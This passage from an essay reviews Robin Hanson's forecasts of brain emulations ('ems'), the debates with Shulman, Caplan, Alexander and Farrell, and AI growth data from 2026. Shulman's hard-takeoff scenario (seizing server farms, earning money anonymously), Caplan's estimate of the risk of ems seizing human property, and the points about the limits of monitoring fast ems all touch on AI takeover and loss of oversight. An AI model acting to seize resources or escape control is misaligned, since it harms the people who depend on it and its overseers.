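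Hanson is right about the long run. Ford's argument works better as a warning about the first few years, when frightened owners might hoard their money instead of spending or investing it. His argument is also weaker for ems than for ordinary robots, because ems would also be customers. Each one would need hardware, energy and cooling, and there could be billions of them.

Ford went on to argue for a supplementary income for most people. In *Why I think Robin Hanson is wrong* (2009), he pointed out that even if everything at Wal-Mart were free, many low-paid workers would still struggle to pay for housing and health care. That is a good reason to worry about people without capital, but it doesn't show that output would fall. In the 1998 paper, Hanson finds that human consumption per person can rise quickly if humans keep a constant fraction of all capital, but the model doesn't ensure that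 they will keep it or share it widely.

### Could one team pull far ahead?

Hanson's forecast is about the world economy, so it assumes the technology spreads. He defended this assumption in a blog post on 22 November 2008, during his debate with Yudkowsky. He expected dozens of groups to try once a project with a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade. When one succeeded, investors would pour money into its rivals, and he couldn't see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

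The leader would then look for cheaper ways to run its emulation. Hanson expected easy savings at first, perhaps making ems hundreds or thousands of times cheaper, and then many small improvements. Someone would start selling ems as soon as they cost much less than the people they could replace. Regulators and customers might take months or years to accept them. After that, he expected the whole economy to settle into a faster growth rate.

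Shulman answered that the first team could put its ems to work on improving ems. He described the process with three quantities: the knowledge the team has built up ($s$), the hardware it owns ($h$), and the number of em researchers each unit of hardware can run ($e$). Knowledge then grows at this rate:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = h \cdot e(s)$$

More knowledge makes ems more efficient, so the same hardware can run more researchers, who produce more knowledge. If efficiency rises exactly in proportion to knowledge, knowledge doubles at regular intervals. If efficiency rises faster than that, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if it rises more slowly, each takes longer. Steady doubling at any particular rate would therefore be a coincidence. A team that suddenly got ten times as much hardware would immediately learn ten times as fast.

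Suppose a thousand human engineers built the first em, and the team then rented enough hardware to run a million em engineers. If the ems could divide the work perfectly, they would do a year of the original team's work in about nine hours. Shulman thought a government could get the hardware by taking over server farms, and a private team could earn the money to rent it by selling music, games or books online without revealing who made them. He called the result a hard takeoff, in which one project gets far ahead before others can react.

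Hanson said this confused having money with having an advantage in making more of it. An em working for its maker gives up what it could earn elsewhere, so its labour isn't free. Rivals could also invest in research. The economist James Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman replied that until the design leaked, the leader would get far more research for each dollar than anyone else.

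Shulman's argument is stronger as long as the secret lasts. A rival with plenty of money but no ems can hire only human researchers, who are scarce and slow to train. Hanson's stronger point is that secrets leak, especially if the leader has to sell ems to pay for its hardware. In an economy that doubles every month, a one-year lead would last twelve doublings.

### Growth in 2026

Hanson's growth forecast doesn't require the machines to be copies of brains, so an economy that is rapidly adopting AI could show early signs of it. The Australian Industry Group's *Global forecasts July 2026* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected world output to grow by 3.0 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027. At those rates, output would double in about 23 and 21 years respectively, still longer than the 15 years that Hanson used as his starting point.

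AI already affects these figures. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) describes demand for AI as a boost to countries that supply the technology, partly offsetting the damage from war. This growth comes from building and selling AI equipment, while Hanson's argument is about what happens when the equipment replaces scarce human labour throughout the economy.

The 1998 paper reports a median projection, based on the growth-mode research, that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. Hanson warned that the uncertainty was large, and a median leaves an even chance of a later date, but the world economy's actual doubling time in 2025 was more than ten times as long.

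The formal model predicts ordinary growth while machines do few jobs, so slow growth doesn't refute the causal argument. In the model, moving a tenth of human labour's weight to computers would raise the steady growth rate from 4.3 to 6.4 percent. Since growth has stayed slow, either AI was doing much less than a tenth of the world's work by mid-2026, or the model exaggerates the effect, or the economy needs longer to adjust than the model allows.

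The 2004 essay reposted by Finney describes how a jump might begin if it were as gradual as the industrial revolution. From a base of 6 percent, growth would reach 8 percent in the first clearly unusual year, then 14, 50, 150 and 500 percent in the next four. Once the change was obvious, people who lived on wages would have only a year or two to find another source of income.

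## How did the chapter become The Age of Em, and what did critics object to?

After 2008 Hanson expanded a short argument about wages and growth into a description of a whole society. At the 2012 Singularity Summit he described a world in which most ems were copies of a few hundred people. He also gave a lecture at Oxford called "Em Econ 101" and wrote a chapter called "What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?". A draft of the full book was circulating by about 2013, and Oxford University Press published *The Age of Em* in 2016.

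The book keeps the main forecasts of the earlier work: ems multiply by copying, most of them earn close to subsistence, and the economy doubles about once a month. What's new is the detail about how ems would live. Hanson assumes that ems are cheap and then asks what standard research in economics, psychology and other fields implies about them, a method he explained again in a 2023 workshop talk, *What if Cheap Emulations?*

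In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander quotes Hanson's estimate of his own accuracy. Hanson expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30 percent of future situations if its key assumptions hold, and for at least 10 percent overall. These figures are consistent with a chance of about one in three that the assumptions hold, or less if parts of the book would also apply to other futures.

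### Hour-long lives and bottle-sized cities

Hanson's treatment of fatigue is typical of his method. He cites research in which people lose about 0.1 percent of their mental performance per minute of work and regain about 1 percent per minute of rest. An hour's work lowers performance by about 6 percent, and six minutes of rest restores it. An employer of ems could skip the rest by copying a fresh em, giving the copy an hour's task and then ending the copy. Hanson calls these short-lived copies "spurs" and expects many of them to last about an hour.

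Ems could also run at different speeds, depending on how much hardware they rent. An hour's flight would feel like six weeks to an em running a thousand times faster than a person. Hanson therefore expects ems to live in very dense cities and rarely travel between them. Some would have robot bodies a few millimetres high, and their cities might be the size of bottles.

Running slowly would make retirement cheap. In Alexander's example, an em costs $100 a year to run at normal speed, and a retired em has saved $10. Running it at a thousandth of normal speed costs ten cents a year, and a 1 percent return on its savings would cover that indefinitely. The retired em would experience about one week every twenty years.

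Copies of the same person would form clans, which might borrow money, accept legal liability and have political representation as units. Humans would live far from the em cities, mostly on income from investments. Hanson expects the era to last a year or two by the calendar, although fast ems would experience it as thousands of years. He doesn't try to predict what comes next.

The book also has a new argument for fast growth, based on how quickly factories could copy themselves. Some 3D printers could print about half of their own parts in three days. Hanson reasoned that if the other half took ten times as long to make, a printer could reproduce itself in five weeks.

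Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, called monthly doubling of the economy the book's "single craziest claim" in a list of ten criticisms on Econlib in June 2016. He expected planning rules, scarce resources and any crucial job ems did badly to slow growth, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. Hanson replied in *Caplan Debate Status*, on his blog, that standard growth models allow far faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers. Caplan's bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt a one-month doubling, since a printer also needs a power station and a chip factory. But they give less support to his limit of twice today's growth rate, for which he gives no calculation.

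### Would employers copy the most docile people?

Caplan's most damaging criticism is about who would be copied. Much of the book argues by analogy that ems will behave as people usually do, because they are copies of people. But Hanson also expects employers to copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group. Caplan thought employers would choose "humble workaholics with minimal personal life", whose lives would differ too much from ordinary people's for the analogy to be reliable.

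In July 2016 Caplan set out why he expected most ems to be slaves in practice:

1. Most humans wouldn't see ems as human, and the law would follow public opinion.
2. Humans would at first control whose brains to copy and the conditions in which the copies woke up.
3. Apart from morals and law, an employer's only selfish reason to treat workers well is that it can't tell how much they are capable of.
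4. With ems it could find out. It could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and then demand the same performance from every other copy under threat of pain.
5. Selection for docility would make an organised revolt unlikely, so human control would last.

Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, so he considers this a very good outcome for humans.

Caplan wrote this list in response to *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson's review of research on slavery. In it, Hanson argued that direct control through pain suits simple work that an overseer can watch, such as rowing a galley or picking cotton. In complex jobs, owners have often let slaves make decisions and keep some of their earnings, because motivation matters more and sabotage is easier. Most em jobs would be complex, so Hanson thought an employer could do about as well by lending an em money and collecting the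 debt.

His history was less reliable than his economics. Hanson wrote that slaves made up about 10 percent of the population in the Roman Empire and the US South. The economist Bradley Hansen responded in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) that some of the review's statements were "simply wrong". The figure for the South is far too low, since the 1860 census found that about a third of the people in the slave states were slaves. That error barely weakens the argument about complex jobs.

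Hanson also points out that the first scans would destroy the original brain, so successful people at the peak of their careers would be unlikely to volunteer unless they expected good treatment. This protects the first ems only if the volunteers are right, and Hanson admits that attitudes to slavery could change later. He also concedes that copies of one productive em could fill a whole slave sector if the law allowed it.

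The dispute therefore depends on whether slavery would be more productive. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson said he had used dozens of articles on productivity and never found one that favoured "robot-like" workers or tortured slaves. Caplan had already objected in June that modern employers avoid using pain because free workers would quit. Research on workers who can leave is weak evidence about slaves, and Caplan's example of Soviet nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed, shows that terror can sometimes produce skilled work.

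Monitoring is a bigger problem for Caplan. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's July post, considered a human owner who checks on workers once a day. For ems running a thousand times faster than humans, nearly three years would pass between checks, a gap he compared to the longest sea voyages of past centuries. Owners could appoint ems as overseers, but would then have to trust them.

Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book. Caplan explained in *Hanson's Predictions* that he used a random number generator to pick pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336 from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology. He judged 80 percent of the claims wrong. Hanson tallied the same verdicts and got 63 percent, half of which came from Caplan's belief that ems would be like robots. Without that belief, the share of wrong claims falls to about 32 percent, so the score depends mostly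 on how far a reader accepts Caplan's view of who gets copied.

In another Econlib post (2016), Caplan compared Hanson with tenured social scientists given the same task. He put Hanson at the 20th percentile for accuracy and at least the 99th for the number of forecasts.

Even if Caplan is right, the forecast of cheap labour still holds. An employer would pay for an em's hardware and its share of the training costs whether the em was a slave or a free worker in debt. Slavery would mainly change how ems live and who keeps any income above those costs.

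Caplan saw a different danger if ems kept ordinary human tempers. Hanson expects ems to respect human property because their own savings depend on the same laws. But if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing everything humans own, Caplan calculated, the risk per calendar year would be around 40 percent. That figure requires about 100 generations a year:

$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 0.39$$

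At a thousand times human speed, a year would contain only about 40 generations of 25 years each, and the risk would be 18 percent. Caplan chose the 0.5 percent figure for illustration, but his point holds for any steady risk. Humans who rely on a legal system could find it alarmingly fragile even if it seems very safe to ems.

### How human would ems stay?

Alexander liked the book much more than Caplan did, but he thought competition would remove most of what makes ems human. Hanson allows for "tweaks", small changes to an em's mind that engineers could find by trial and error without understanding the whole brain. Alexander expected these to go much further than Hanson does. Employers could apply the equivalent of a stimulant to selected parts of the brain and reload a saved copy if anything went wrong. They could also control an em's reward centre so that it wanted only to do its task.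 He compared the result to an economy in which machines trade with each other and nobody benefits.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander underrated how useful ordinary human habits are at work. He argued that workers who take breaks get more done, that a wandering mind can notice hidden problems, and that people who concentrate only on their immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships. Evolution kept these traits because they helped our ancestors compete, so Hanson expected engineers to adapt them before removing them. He added that Alexander worked full time as a psychiatrist and wrote long essays in his spare time, which made him the sort of person an em economy would copy.

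Hanson's reply works better for the first ems than for later ones. He himself argued that two willing workers can set the wage for a whole trade, and a successful tweak could spread just as fast. A reader of Hanson's post gave the example of a modified em that does the same work with 10 percent less processing power. Every competing firm would have to adopt it or pay more for computers. Researchers would have thousands of years of em experience in which to find such changes. Hanson said he wasn't offering long-term assurances.

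### Can social science predict this much?

Hanson defends long-range forecasting by citing a study that found a thousand published technology forecasts more accurate than chance, even 10 to 25 years ahead. He also praises the engineer John Watkins's 1900 predictions about life a century later. Alexander checked the 28 predictions and judged only eight even partly correct. Watkins foresaw cameras that send pictures around the world, but he also expected strawberries as large as apples and an alphabet without C, X or Q.

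Alexander traced some of those mistakes to the assumption that people will eventually adopt whatever is most efficient, which he also found in Hanson. English spelling might work well without C, X and Q, but nobody has removed them. Hanson likewise discusses how ems might use prediction markets, which pool information through betting and which he has promoted for decades with mixed success.

The political scientist Henry Farrell (2016) pressed this objection further in *The Age of Em Won't Happen*. He wrote that evolution and competition do produce new social forms, but haltingly and in unexpected ways. Firms come to resemble one another at least as much through politics and imitation as through finding the best solution. Social scientists can therefore identify the forces that limit possible futures, but they can't pick out one future in detail. Farrell still enjoyed the book, and valued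 it much as he would good science fiction.

Farrell also thought Hanson was inconsistent about whether ems would be free. Hanson sometimes suggests that ems could detect enslavement and refuse to cooperate, and sometimes that whether they are free makes little difference to his forecast. Farrell preferred the novels of Hannu Rajaniemi, in which the techniques for making emulations also let their owners reshape and break them, and power comes from hierarchy instead of markets. Neel Krishnaswami, commenting on the post, added that economics usually takes people's preferences as given, so much of the theory no longer applies if owners can rewrite what workers want.

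Hanson responded generally on Overcoming Bias that many critics of the book are really critics of social science. He said they accept guesses about the future based on physics or computing, but not on research about people. He had made a similar complaint about the podcast host Nikola Danaylov, who read the draft and called some of its ideas extremist politics disguised as science. Danaylov objected, for example, to forecasts that some ems would run faster and have more votes than others. In *Is Social Science Extremist?*, Hanson answered that Danaylov seemed to reject a prediction because he disliked the outcome.

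That is a fair answer to Danaylov but not to Farrell, who accepts that social science can identify causes. Farrell's objection also applies to some forecasts more than others. The wage forecast depends only on cheap copying and a few competing suppliers. Forecasts about clans, voting or swear words (which get two pages) depend on ems settling on particular customs when many others might work equally well. The book is most reliable where it repeats the 1994 and 2008 arguments, and becomes less reliable as it adds detail.

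### Would emulation come first?

The book's forecast depends on emulations arriving before other machines can do most human work. Hanson still expected this mainly because copying a mind takes less understanding than designing one. He also informally surveyed AI researchers, who typically said their own fields had come 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability in twenty years. At a constant pace, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years in total. He thought emulation might take roughly a century.

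Alexander objected that Hanson had applied different standards to AI and emulation. Hanson set aside published surveys of AI researchers, which generally gave less than 50 years, in favour of his own conversations. For emulation, he relied on a few optimistic futurists rather than a survey of neuroscientists. He cited a study of crop productivity to argue that more research money wouldn't speed up AI much.

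Alexander added that engineers have usually built new machines before they understood how biology does the same job. The Wright brothers' first plane didn't flap its wings, and cars don't have muscles. Attempts to copy nervous systems had gone badly by 2016. OpenWorm, a project to simulate a tiny worm with few neurons, was "reluctant to make bold claims" about how closely its model behaved like the real animal. Hanson replied that he claimed more expertise on what would follow from the scenario than on how likely it was.

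The first reader to comment on Farrell's post, a computing professional called Matt, predicted that by the time emulations were ready, ordinary AI would leave them little work. Mark Bahner, commenting on Econlib, asked why anyone would use a copy of the world's best taxi driver to run a car when they could use software that didn't care how they treated it.

Progress since then supports these critics. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes evidence from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that language models can improve in rapid surges. In a few years they can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding. If that is right, a constant pace was a poor assumption for Hanson's estimate of 200 to 400 years.

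Jason Furman had about 35 staff when he ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, argues that about ten people with AI could now do most of their work, though many of his friends and former colleagues disagreed. Effects on the whole labour market are harder to find. "There is still no sign of economy-wide job destruction," the economist Erik Brynjolfsson said in August 2026, according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), although he expects AI to affect entry-level jobs. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) likewise predicts that AI will take over many tasks within jobs, but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

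In his 2023 talk, Hanson suggested that the age of em could begin in the next century, with a transition lasting less than a decade. He spoke about the scenario again in Puerto Rico in February 2026, at a conference run by the Foresight Institute (2026), which describes the talk as a "rigorous thought experiment". That phrase now describes the book better than "forecast" does, because any future em would have to compete with AI workers that companies can already copy and that don't need a scanned brain.

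### Copied workers that were never people

Hanson's wage argument applies to AI workers with few changes. A company can spread the cost of training a model over millions of copies, so competition should push the price of the model's work towards the cost of running it. Hanson had to assume that some capable people would stay willing to live on very little, which was one of the weaker steps in his argument, but a company can copy an AI model without finding such volunteers. His growth argument also applies, since it never required the machines to be emulations.

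Most of what the book added doesn't apply to software that a company trains for a job, because clans, retirement, rest breaks and office friendships all come from the human minds that ems inherit. Caplan's picture of a worker with no personal life was doubtful for copies of ambitious professionals, but it is easier to believe of such software.

Human owners would also lose some of the protection Hanson expected. He hoped that ems would respect human savings because they would have savings and retirement plans too. An AI worker that owns nothing has no such reason to defend property rights. People living on investments would depend on the companies and governments that control the machines, and on how well the machines follow instructions.
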